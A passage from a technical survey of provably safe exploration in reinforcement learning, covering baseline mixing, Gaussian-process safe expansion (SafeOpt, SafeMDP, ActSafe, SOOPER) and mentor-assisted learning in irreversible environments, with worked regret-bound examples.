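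Roknilamouki and colleagues replace star-convexity with the Local Point Assumption. It requires that every action within a small distance ε of the safe action be available, and that any action whose cost is within ι of the limit can be scaled back slightly towards the safe one. Between these two regions, the action set can have any shape, including gaps. The assumption is not strictly weaker than star-convexity, because it requires other actions to be available on all sides of the safe action. The truck's slowest speed would not qualify as the safe action, since the truck cannot go any slower.

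Their algorithm starts with a cautious exploration phase, in which the agent takes random actions at distance ε from the safe one. These actions are safe because ε is small compared with the gap. By the end of this phase, the agent knows the constraint well enough that small changes in its estimates no longer affect any action whose cost is more than ι below the limit. Actions closer to the limit may still be ruled out, but they have a scaled-back version nearby. The agent then continues with an algorithm much like that of Amani and colleagues. The regret bound for this second phase has the same order as in the star-convex case, apart from the treatment of the horizon and the constants.

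The first phase can be very long, because the number of episodes the theorem requires for it grows as 1/(ε²ι²). With two features, ε = ι = 0.1, a noise level of 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a run of ten million episodes of 10 steps each, the theorem requires a first phase of about 2.8 million episodes. Halving both ε and ι makes this phase 16 times longer.

In a simulation of the merging car, 2,000 cautious episodes were enough for sublinear regret, and the algorithm never broke the constraint it had to learn, which was to keep the car in its lane. It did not have to learn to avoid collisions, because a separate module, trained beforehand, blocked every action that would have led to one.

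### Mixing exploration with a safe baseline

A hard constraint can be stricter than necessary. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which may briefly draw a lot of power as long as it does not empty its battery. They instead limit the expected total over each episode and assume that the agent knows a baseline policy that stays within this limit with some slack. Such policies often exist already. Self-driving cars, for instance, can fall back on hand-written rules.

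With this kind of limit, the agent can mix an untested policy with the baseline, as the drone did with its two routes, instead of shrinking actions. It can do this whatever the shape of the set of actions, so it doesn't need star-convexity. If the baseline has an expected cost of B, the untested policy costs at most W and the limit is L, then the agent can safely run the untested policy with any probability

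p ≤ (L − B)/(W − B).

The numerator is the slack. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, each costing at most 1, and the limit is 5. Before the agent has any data, it must assume that an untested policy might cost 20. Data might later reduce this worst case to 8. The table shows the largest permitted share of exploration, and its last column shows what happens if a crash can cost 1,000.

| Expected cost of baseline | Slack | Worst case 8 | Worst case 20 | Worst case 1,000 |
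|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.2% | 0.66% | 0.01% |

If costs have no upper bound, the agent is not allowed to explore at all under this rule. Even with bounded costs, the exploration it permits can do a lot of damage. With a slack of 1 and a worst case of 20, the agent explores in one episode out of 16, and each of these may cost four times the limit. The bound of 20 also depends on the reset, because if the truck fell into a ravine and stayed there, the damage would continue beyond the episode.

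Kitamura and colleagues use mixtures only in their proof. Their algorithm scores each action by an optimistic estimate of its reward plus λ times a pessimistic estimate of its safety, and its policy takes higher-scoring actions more often. The algorithm looks for the smallest λ at which the resulting policy as a whole passes a pessimistic safety test. If the policy fails even at the largest λ, the algorithm runs the baseline for that episode.

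The test can fail only while the agent is too uncertain about the baseline. It fails in at most order d³H⁴/ξ² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where ξ is the slack. For d = 2 features and H = 10 steps, ignoring constants, this is 80,000 episodes with a slack of 1 and 8 million with a slack of 0.1.

The regret is of order

H²√(d³K) + d³H⁴/ξ² + H⁴√(d⁵K)/ξ.

The first term is the regret of LSVI-UCB without constraints. Reducing the slack by a factor of ten multiplies the second term by 100 and the third by 10. A lower bound for bandits shows that the factor 1/ξ² in the second term is unavoidable, but Kitamura and colleagues leave open whether the third term has to depend on ξ. Their algorithm handles only one constraint and requires every episode to start from the same state.

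### Exploring before the rewards are known

In reward-free exploration, an agent first collects data without seeing any rewards, and must then be able to find a near-optimal policy for whatever reward function it receives. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, prove that under certain conditions, exploring under a safety constraint requires almost no additional samples, even though the agent must learn about the whole environment.

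The expected cost of every episode must stay within a limit. The agent knows the cost function and a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin, but it doesn't know the transition probabilities. For each policy, it calculates how wrong its model could be about the policy's total reward or cost. It runs the policy with the largest possible error, choosing only from policies that would stay within the limit even if the model underestimated their cost by that much. It uses the baseline while the model is too inaccurate to show that any other policy is safe. Exploration ends when the largest possible error among the policies shown to be safe is below a threshold.

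The final task can have a different constraint, so the agent may later need to know about policies that were unsafe during exploration. Huang and colleagues solve this problem by considering safe mixtures of an unsafe policy with the baseline. If the model had a large error for the unsafe policy, it would also have a noticeable error for the mixture. So once the error is at most e for all certified policies, it is at most 2e/k for every policy, where k is the part of the slack set aside for exploration. If k is 0.1 on a scale where an episode's total cost is at most 1, the bound for unsafe policies is 20e.

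With S states and A actions, reward-free exploration without constraints takes about HS²A/ε² episodes to find policies within ε of the best, ignoring logarithms. If only the exploration has to be safe, the bound becomes

(HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/slack²),

where Δ is the slack of the safest possible policy. The claim of "nearly no additional" samples therefore concerns how the bound grows with H, S, A and 1/ε. A margin of Δ = 0.2 multiplies it by 25. If the final policy also has to satisfy a constraint and the smallest margin is again 0.2, the main term grows by another factor of 25. The baseline's slack matters less. With ε = 0.01 and a slack of 0.1, it adds only 1 percent.

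Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for low-rank MDPs, which are linear MDPs whose features the agent does not know. The agent needs a finite set of candidate models that contains the true one, and a procedure for finding the candidate that best fits the data. Here the slack also affects the main term, and a slack of 0.1 multiplies that term by 100.

### Several objectives

Safe exploration is also possible for agents with several goals, such as a truck that should be both fast and economical. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) look for safe policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other safe policy is better on one goal and at least as good on all the others. Some of these policies may be inferior to unsafe ones, so finding the Pareto-optimal policies without constraints and then discarding the unsafe ones could miss them.

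The user assigns a weight to each goal, and the algorithm minimizes a smoothed version of the largest weighted shortfall. Each goal's shortfall is measured from the best value any safe policy can achieve on it. To explore, the algorithm applies the mixing rule directly, starting from the highest cost an episode could have and tightening this bound as data come in. With high probability, every policy it runs meets the constraints in expectation, and the final policy's distance from the best shrinks as 1/√T, where T is now the number of episodes. A second version explores once and can then compute a safe policy for any weights without further interaction.

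These guarantees are for finite sets of states and actions, so the bounds grow with the number of states. They also grow with (maximum cost/slack)², which is 400 for a maximum cost of 20 and a slack of 1, and 40,000 for a slack of 0.1. Halving the slack quadruples this factor, and because the error shrinks as 1/√T, the agent then needs 16 times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

Li and colleagues also consider an agent that knows no safe policy at the start. It first searches for one, and its total violation stays below a constant that does not depend on how long it runs afterwards. This constant can be very large. For 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps per episode and an achievable slack of 1, the bound on the length of the search is of order eight billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result does not contradict the lower bound of Wei and colleagues, under which violations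 grow with √K, because Li and colleagues assume that some policy has slack and count violations only in expectation. Wei and colleagues count violations at every step, and in their setting the safe actions may lie exactly on the limit.

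## Smooth dynamics and smoothly varying risk

A linear MDP requires features that make rewards, costs and transitions exactly linear. When no one can supply them, an agent can instead assume that similar situations are similarly dangerous. For example, if a robot arm is clearly safe at 2 metres per second, it is probably still safe at 2.1. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) points out that several different methods use some notion of similarity between state-action pairs to learn what is safe.

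The simplest version is a Lipschitz bound. Let r(s) be the safety margin of situation s, which must not fall below 0, and let d(s, s′) be the distance between two situations. The bound is

|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ L·d(s, s′),

where L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change.

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions that describes similarity in more detail, using a kernel that gives the correlation between the function's values at any two points. With the common squared exponential kernel, this correlation fades over a distance called the length scale. One precise measurement reduces the standard deviation to 10 percent of its original value a tenth of a length scale away and to 80 percent one length scale away, and has almost no effect at three length scales. The GP therefore gives the agent a confidence interval for every situation, including those it has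 never visited. The guarantees below assume that the true function is fixed and that there is a known bound on its norm, which measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel.

### One step of safe expansion

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses this assumption to enlarge a set of safe actions. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies it to the controller of a flying robot, whose performance must stay above a threshold. Suppose the controller has one setting between 0 and 10, and the margin above the threshold changes by at most 0.5 per unit. Tests at setting 2, the known safe one, show a margin between 1.0 and 1.6. The agent can certify a new setting s if some certified setting s′, with lowest plausible margin l(s′), satisfies

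l(s′) − L·|s − s′| ≥ 0.

Since 1.0 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, the agent can certify every setting from 0 to 4.

SafeOpt next tests the most uncertain setting among those that might beat the best one so far or might expand the safe set. The margin at setting 4 could be as high as 1.6 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.6, which would certify settings up to 9.2, so setting 4 is a candidate. If tests there show a margin between 0.6 and 1.0, the safe set grows to 5.2. If tests at 5.2 then show a margin between 0.2 and 0.4, it grows only to 5.6. The steps get shorter as the agent approaches the limit, and it stops slightly short of it because its measurements are never exact.

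If settings between 6 and 7 are unsafe, the agent never gets past them, even if the best setting is 8. As *GoSafe* (2021) explains, SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the best setting connected to the initial safe set. Underestimating L is more dangerous. If the margin really falls by 1 per unit, from 1.3 at setting 2 to −0.7 at setting 4, the agent wrongly certifies setting 4 as safe and then tests it.

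Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, prove that safe expansion needs some assumption of this kind. Their agent keeps a list of possible outcomes for each action and stays in a zone where it can remain safe forever, whichever of them occur. Once this zone is as large as the list allows, it can grow only if the agent rules out an outcome of some action outside it. All the agent's data come from inside the zone, so those data must give it information about actions outside. Their algorithm alternates between enlarging the zone and shortening the list until neither changes. The final zone may still be smaller than the largest one that is actually safe.

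### Safe places with no way back

An agent using SafeOpt can test any certified setting at any time because its decisions do not change the state. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that this allows simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees. In an MDP, the agent first has to reach the situation it wants to test, and may then be unable to leave.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as preserving the agent's ability to return home. The paper calls an environment ergodic if every state can be reached from every other under some policy. Other authors call this condition communicating, and it is weaker than ergodicity in the usual sense. Most physical systems do not meet it. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot take off again. The agent may therefore use only policies that, according to its current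 beliefs, would let it return home with at least a chosen probability, such as 98 percent, if an operator recalled it at a random time.

The same return plan has to work in every possible world. Suppose a valley has two exits, one leading home and the other to a dead end, and a robot does not know which is which. Entering the valley is unsafe, even though a way home exists, because no single plan gets the robot home in both cases.

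Deciding whether any sufficiently safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can compute efficiently. They simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. In this environment, caution helped the rover learn, but too much caution reduced the benefit. An ordinary exploration algorithm soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the entropy of its terrain model, a measure of its uncertainty, by 3,214. When the rover had to keep a 98 percent probability of being able to return, the reduction was 7,680, and at 70 percent it was 35,975.

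*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines the return requirement with SafeOpt's expansion rule. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the agent visit a new state only if the expansion rule certifies the state as safe, the agent can step into it from the current safe set, and some route back passes only through certified states. The agent must know in advance where each action leads, and learns only which states are dangerous.

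In the paper's simulation of Mars, the rover explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. Without the return requirement, it quickly got stuck. Without the safety threshold, it followed a path across the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe move.

### Information gain

How many measurements such an agent needs depends on the information gain, the most that T noisy measurements can reveal about the unknown function. In a GP, each measurement adds

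½·ln(1 + u²/σ²),

where u is the agent's standard deviation at that point beforehand and σ is that of the noise. A measurement with u = σ adds about 0.35. If the total cannot exceed 52, then at most 150 measurements can have an uncertainty of σ or more, even in a run of a million. Information gain therefore plays much the same role as the eluder dimension.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and finds the whole safely reachable region, up to accuracy ε, once the number of measurements t satisfies

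t/(β·γ) ≥ C·N/ε².

Here γ is the information gain, N the number of safely reachable states, C a constant that depends on the noise, and √β the half-width of the confidence intervals in standard deviations. The intervals in this theorem are far too wide to use. If the information gain is 10 after 100 measurements and δ is 0.01, they extend about 1,500 standard deviations in each direction. The rover simulation used 1.4 standard deviations, so the theorem does not cover it. Later analyses narrowed this gap. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that gives about 6.4 for the same figures and a norm bound of 1.

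### ActSafe

SafeMDP requires the agent to know the effects of its actions. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) learns them over a series of episodes, each of which must keep its expected total cost within a limit. The agent knows the reward and cost functions and starts with at least one policy that meets the limit. The analysis also assumes that the dynamics and costs are Lipschitz, the noise is Gaussian, and the dynamics have a bounded norm under the kernel.

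After each episode, the agent updates a GP model and keeps every version of the dynamics that fits the data. A policy's pessimistic cost is its highest expected cost under any of these versions. The agent certifies a new policy if

(pessimistic cost of a certified policy) + (distance between the two policies) ≤ limit,

which is SafeOpt's rule with policies in place of settings.

The agent first ignores rewards and runs the certified policy that could pass through the most model uncertainty. An agent that only pursued reward might never certify the best policy, because the data needed to certify it may lie where rewards are low. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximizing reward within the safe set.

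The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every episode stays within the limit. After the first stage, the agent's policy is within ε of the best policy it could have certified in a given number of expansions if it had known the dynamics to precision ε. The required number of episodes grows with the information gain, with 1/ε² and with the sixth power of the episode length.

Expansion under this rule is also very slow. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, the noise level is 0.1, and the Lipschitz constants and the largest cost per step are all 1. Two policies whose actions differ by 0.001 at every step are then about 100 apart, which is the most an episode can cost.

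The practical version drops the distance rule and accepts any policy whose cost stays within the limit under every plausible model. With GP models on a simulated pendulum and a cart balancing a pole, it incurred no costs while learning, whereas a variant that relied on the average model did. The practical version ended with lower rewards than the unsafe methods. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the GP with an ensemble of neural networks and allowed a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations did not count. After that, the agent still violated the limits, but much less than other methods did.

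### SOOPER

An agent using ActSafe can earn very little during the first stage. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that pursues reward from the first episode. It relies on a baseline policy, called the prior policy, which can come from a simulator or recorded data. This policy must be safe but may be slow.

Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what it would cost to take the action and then follow the prior policy. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over. Suppose a race car has a limit of 10 and has used 4, and the estimate for its next action is 5. The total is 9, so it takes the action, which costs 1. The next action it considers has an estimate of 6, which would bring the total to 11, so it hands over to the prior policy. The previous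 check showed that this handover keeps the expected total to at most 9.

The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty for model uncertainty at every step, and in the theorem this penalty is large. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, a maximum cost of 1, noise of 0.1 and confidence intervals of two standard deviations on each side, an uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step adds almost 6 to the estimate. The agent will therefore hand over often until its model is very accurate.

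The agent looks for better policies by practising in episodes simulated by its model. A simulated episode ends where the real agent would hand control to the prior policy, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. The agent learns to avoid handovers when it can earn more without them. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, which leads it to gather data that will later let it certify more actions.

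Wendl and colleagues prove that with high probability every episode meets the limit in expectation, and that regret over N episodes is of order

Γ^(7/2)·√N,

where Γ is the information gain after N·log N observations. The assumptions resemble those of ActSafe, but the agent must know the Lipschitz constants, and the prior policy must meet the limit under every model that is plausible at the start.

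SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the prior policy. It did the same on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, where it ended with about twice the prior policy's reward. These experiments used neural network ensembles, whose uncertainty estimates seem to work well but lack the theorem's guarantee.

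### Learning without episodes

ActSafe and SOOPER both rely on resets. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) has the agent reset itself by choosing only trajectories that are safe and end in a suitable starting position, each with high probability. Prajapat and colleagues go further and let the agent learn from a single unbroken run. In their drone example, the locations of the obstacles are known, but exactly how the drone will respond to its controls is not.

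Every plan must avoid the obstacles and end in a known safe region under all the dynamics that fit the data. Under at least one of them, it must also pass through a situation where the drone's model is highly uncertain. If the drone gets there, it collects the intended data. If it drifts far enough off course, its model must have been wrong somewhere, and the data from that stretch are informative too.

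With high probability, the drone stays safe forever and finishes exploring after a bounded number of plans. A second algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as much as a given task requires. It replans in mid-flight and always keeps a safe route back, but rarely needs it. Its final policy is close to the best plan the drone could have followed with perfect knowledge of the dynamics, within a tolerance whose minimum depends on the noise.

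This comparison leaves out some good plans. The reference plan must end in the safe region, and a continuous series of safe plans must connect it to those the agent can already certify. A plan that enters heaven fails the first condition because heaven has no exit. The safe region must also be large enough to be useful and well understood from the start, since the agent must be able to stay in it indefinitely and move between any two points in it under all plausible dynamics.

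### Abstaining when losses have no limit

Smoothness can also protect an agent that has no safe region to return to, provided it can decline to act. In Liaw and Plaut's bandit, abstaining earns 0 and committing can lose any amount. Committing earns a positive reward on one familiar input, and the reward for committing changes at a rate of at most L as inputs move away from that one. The agent has no mentor to ask about other inputs.

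Both of their impossibility theorems have short proofs. To show that a careless first commitment can lead to infinite expected regret, let committing earn 1 − L·x, where x is the input's distance from the familiar one. The expected regret is then at least L times the average distance, minus 1, so it is infinite if the average distance is infinite. In the dilemma, where every input lies at distance T, let committing earn 1 or 1 − L·T with equal probability. Never committing has an expected regret of T/2, and committing even once has an expected regret of at least (L·T − 1)/2. Abstaining doesn't reveal which case holds, so regret grows linearly with T.

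A cautious algorithm succeeds when inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. It always abstains at distances beyond about ln T, which is 13.8 for a million rounds. It divides the nearer region into small cubes and commits in each one until it learns from the data that committing there is harmful. Unlike SafeOpt, which is designed to avoid mistakes, this algorithm allows them but limits the loss from each to roughly L·ln T.

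For inputs with n dimensions, the regret is of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·p,

where p is the probability of an input farther away than ln T. If this probability falls in inverse proportion to distance, the agent abstains on about 7 percent of a million rounds and still on 5 percent of a billion. The agent must know L, the noise level and T. Liaw and Plaut also point out that a long enough run can make up for any single loss in their model, so it does not include traps.

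### What happens with many inputs

Similarity helps less as the number of dimensions grows, because a situation can be unfamiliar in more directions. Ten cells of width 0.1 cover a line of length 1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same resolution takes ten billion. The table shows how this affects two of the quantities above, leaving out constants and logarithms. The information gain is for a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν = 5/2, the kind Turchetta and colleagues used for Mars. It grows as T^(d/(2ν+d)) in d dimensions.

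| Dimensions | Information gain after a million measurements | Rounds until the abstaining agent's average regret is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 52 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 trillion |
| 100 | 520,000 | 10^102 |

Even these figures are optimistic. Including the factor (ln T)^(n+1) raises the 1,000 rounds for a single dimension to about 350 billion.

SOOPER's regret bound raises the information gain to the power 7/2, so it is even more sensitive. With a Matérn kernel, the bound is sublinear only if ν is greater than 3d, where d counts both state and action variables. The Mars kernel is not smooth enough even for d = 1. The squared exponential kernel describes much smoother functions, and its information gain grows only as a power of log T. The bound is then sublinear for any d, but the exponent of the logarithm still rises with d.

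Better proofs may improve these rates, but Liaw and Plaut do not expect to remove the dependence on dimension entirely. For the squared exponential kernel, Prajapat and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of samples that matches their algorithm's sample complexity up to logarithmic factors.

An agent with rich inputs therefore needs a compact description of its situation. In one of SOOPER's experiments, the agent saw three stacked images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. Wendl and colleagues learned the dynamics from the output of a pretrained image encoder instead of applying the similarity assumption to the pixels, and the agent stayed within its limit. For the theorem to apply, however, situations that are close together in the encoder's output would also have to be similarly dangerous. Pixels lack this property, since a traffic light that turns from green to red changes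 very few of them. An encoder trained on other data may lack it too, and the agent cannot check this safely in situations it has never visited.

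## Irreversible environments with a mentor to ask

An agent in an unfamiliar situation, with no safe region to return to, can ask someone who knows more. In Heaven or Hell, a person who has seen behind the doors can tell the agent which one to choose, which it could not safely learn by exploring. An agent that asked before every action would never work on its own, so researchers look for algorithms that keep both the regret and the number of questions sublinear.

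### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy proved a regret bound for such an agent without assuming resets or ruling out traps. On each round, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor chooses the action, and the agent sees that action and the state that follows. The agent knows the reward of every state and has a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies a finite MDP and how often the mentor takes each action in each state.

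The mentor must meet two conditions in every state:

1. It never takes an action that lowers the reward the agent can obtain in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
2. It takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε.

The second condition is mild. A mountain guide who never steps on thin ice but takes the best route only one time in eight qualifies with ε = 0.1.

The algorithm is a form of posterior sampling. At the start of each interval of several rounds, the agent draws a hypothesis and adopts the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks that the mentor might take that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If the check fails, it delegates to the mentor. After each round, it updates the hypotheses' probabilities with Bayes' rule and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. If it drops the hypothesis it was following,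 it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates when none does.

Under the mentor's first condition, an action that the mentor sometimes takes cannot lead into a trap. An action that passes the check under every remaining hypothesis is therefore safe, as long as the true hypothesis is among them.

The second condition limits the number of delegations. Suppose the agent's current hypothesis recommends crossing a snowfield, and under another remaining hypothesis the guide never crosses it. If the first hypothesis is right, the guide crosses more than a tenth of the time, so watching the guide helps to tell the two apart. The agent starts with an uncertainty of ln N, and each delegation reduces it on average by at least

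η·ln(1 + ε·(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)).

With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the starting uncertainty is 2.3 and the reduction per delegation is at least 0.00038. The agent therefore delegates at most about 6,100 times on average, however long it runs, unless it drops the true hypothesis. Without the second condition, the guide might always take a slow path around the snowfield, and the agent would never learn whether the snowfield is safe.

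An agent that drops hypotheses may drop the true one. The probability of this is at most (N − 1)·η, which is 9 percent here. But an agent that never dropped any would keep delegating as long as some hypothesis, however unlikely, implied that the action might be unsafe. A lower threshold reduces the risk but allows more delegations.

Kosoy's agent discounts future rewards, which gives it a planning horizon of h steps. If η shrinks as h^(−1/4) and the intervals grow as h^(1/4), the regret is of order h^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order h^(1/4). Leaving out a constant, the bound on the average loss per step is

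(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) / h)^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions and t is roughly the reward lost through the worst recoverable mistake. For the example above with t = 9, this falls to 0.1 at a horizon of about 3.5 trillion steps. The factor N⁶ is mostly to blame, since doubling the number of hypotheses makes the required horizon more than 64 times longer. Delegation stays rare by comparison. Again leaving out constants, the agent delegates at most about six million times in this example, with a probability of 80 percent.

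This regret is measured against the optimal policy, so the agent can end up performing far better than its mentor, which it could not do by always delegating. In a bandit, for example, no action leads to a trap, so even a mentor who picks arms at random meets both conditions. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would have linear regret.

The restriction to finite MDPs matters too. Suppose an agent fills a barn with seed, one sack a day, and must eventually plant everything at once. Only one of two varieties will grow, and the harvest is proportional to the number of sacks of that variety. A mentor who picks a variety at random each day wastes one sack per wrong pick, so no single pick is a trap, and half the picks are right. But the mentor behaves the same whichever variety grows, so the agent learns nothing about which one will grow until it plants. Whatever mix it chooses, it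 loses at least half the harvest in one of the two worlds. Longer planning horizons require a larger barn, so no single finite MDP describes every version of the problem.

### Maximizing the chance of survival

With finitely many states, an agent could eventually ask about every one of them. In the real world, it will probably never see exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many situations and at first consider only safety. On each step, the agent sees an input and either acts on its own or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. Each action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it does not cause a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a car crash or a serious medical error. The agent tries to maximize

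μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

its chance of getting through all T steps. Its regret is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of its own.

Sublinear regret is too weak a goal here. Suppose the agent runs for T steps with a risk of 1/√T on each, so that its average risk goes to zero as T grows. Over 10,000 steps, the risk is 1 percent per step, and the chance of surviving the whole run is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^(−44). Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total regret to go to zero as T grows. An agent can do this only by acting more carefully in longer runs.

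The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns entirely from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply an answer to similar inputs. Let m(x) be the mentor's action for input x. Local generalization requires that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

Local generalization means that using the mentor's answer for x′ in a similar situation x is almost as safe as using the right answer for x. If a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and L is 0.02 per millimetre, then ignoring a 3.1 mm spot adds at most 0.002 to the risk. Lipschitz payoffs imply this property if the mentor always chooses the safest action. But local generalization does not restrict actions that the mentor never takes, which can be arbitrarily dangerous.

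### Why rare questions are not enough in general

Even with local generalization and a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that every algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions has unbounded regret in the worst case. The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is safe at the edges, but its payoff falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions have the same payoff at the edges, learning which action is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in the next.

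Suppose inputs are random, L = 1, and the agent asks 10,000 questions in a run of 100 million steps. With a million sections, the agent asks nothing in at least 99 percent of them, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. A wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 4 million, but these risks add up to about 12.4 over the run. The agent's chance of survival is therefore roughly e^(−12.4), or 4 in a million, whereas the mentor would have been certain to survive.

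In the worst case, the number of sections is large compared with the number of questions but small compared with the number of steps. Such a number always exists for long enough runs if the number of questions grows sublinearly with the number of steps. If the sections are too small, each wrong action is nearly harmless. With 100 million sections, for example, the agent survives with a probability of about 88 percent.

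### VC and Littlestone dimension

In this construction, the class of policies the mentor might have becomes richer as T grows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that the agent can succeed if this class is simple enough for ordinary prediction. The VC dimension of a class of policies with two actions is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains every possible combination of actions. Suppose a driver brakes whenever the distance to the next car is below some threshold. At any one distance, some thresholds lead to braking and others do not, but no threshold leads to braking at only the longer of two distances, so the VC dimension is 1.

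The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible predictor, even though some policy in the class is always right. It is infinite for thresholds because the adversary can always choose a distance between the longest one at which the driver is known to brake and the shortest one at which the driver is known not to, and then declare the agent's prediction wrong.

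A finite Littlestone dimension is enough for any sequence of inputs, and a finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are σ-smooth, which means that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution. With σ = 0.01, a range of distances with a baseline probability of 0.1 percent can have a probability of at most 10 percent on any step, so the adversary can't aim exactly at the threshold.

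In the padlock example, the agent had to find the code by trying codes, so a VC dimension of 1 did not help. If a mentor enters the code, the task becomes a prediction problem again, because the agent only has to learn what the mentor would do. Local generalization is still necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid all mistakes, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove is impossible even for σ-smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

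### From prediction to reward in three reductions

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend this approach from survival to reward. They start with a standard prediction algorithm and convert its guarantee in three steps, called reductions. The following example has two actions, states on a line of length 1, a Littlestone dimension of 5, L = 1 and a run of 100 million steps.

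The first reduction lowers the number of questions. A standard algorithm that learns the mentor's action after every step makes at most 5 mistakes. The new algorithm asks on a random 1 percent of steps, a million in total, and learns only from those. Because these steps are a random sample, each mistake on them stands for about 100 mistakes in the whole run, so the expected total is at most 5 × 100 = 500. In general, if the original algorithm makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps, an algorithm that asks k questions in T steps makes at most

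(T/k)·R(k).

This step relies on realizability, meaning here that the mentor's policy belongs to the known policy class. Without it, typical bounds on R(k) are of order √k, and the number of mistakes is at least of order √T, which is too many for the later steps.

The second reduction limits the harm from each mistake. The agent follows the prediction algorithm only if it has already asked for help in a state within distance r of the current one and the mentor took the action the agent now intends to take. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and stores the answer. By local generalization, each mistake the agent makes under this rule adds at most L·r to the risk. With r = 0.0001, the 500 mistakes add at most 0.05 in total.

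The agent asks at most about 20,500 of these extra questions, in addition to the million random ones. When it asks because a state is unfamiliar, its intended action is wrong in at most 500 cases. In the rest, the state must be more than r away from every stored state with that action, and a line of length 1 has room for only about 10,000 such states per action.

This calculation also shows why realizability matters. With √T mistakes, the total risk would vanish only if r shrank faster than 1/√T, and covering a two-dimensional space at that resolution takes more than T questions.

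The third reduction turns safety into reward without changing the algorithm. The environment is now an MDP with infinitely many states, no resets, and possibly states from which the agent cannot return. Regret is the mentor's expected reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. If the mentor would have entered Heaven and the agent enters Hell, regret grows by 1 on every later step.

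The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour does not depend on them and its guarantee holds for every possible set of payoffs at once. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent transition probabilities. They then split the regret into two parts, one from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and one from taking worse actions in the states the agent does reach. In the example, the probability of being in any set of states at any given time differs by at most 0.05 from what it would have been under the mentor. The first part of the regret is then at most 0.05·T and the second at most 0.05, so the total is at most about 5 million, or 0.05 per step.

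For an n-dimensional state space, Plaut and colleagues set

k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r = T^(−1/(n+1)).

The regret is then at most of order

L·T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d·log T + 1/σ),

where d is the VC dimension. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, it takes the place of d and the term 1/σ disappears. The number of questions is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times the sum of d, 1/σ and the nth power of the diameter of the region the agent visits. Plaut and colleagues believe that this is the first guarantee of sublinear regret for MDPs with irreversible dynamics and infinitely many states.

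### What the conditions rule out

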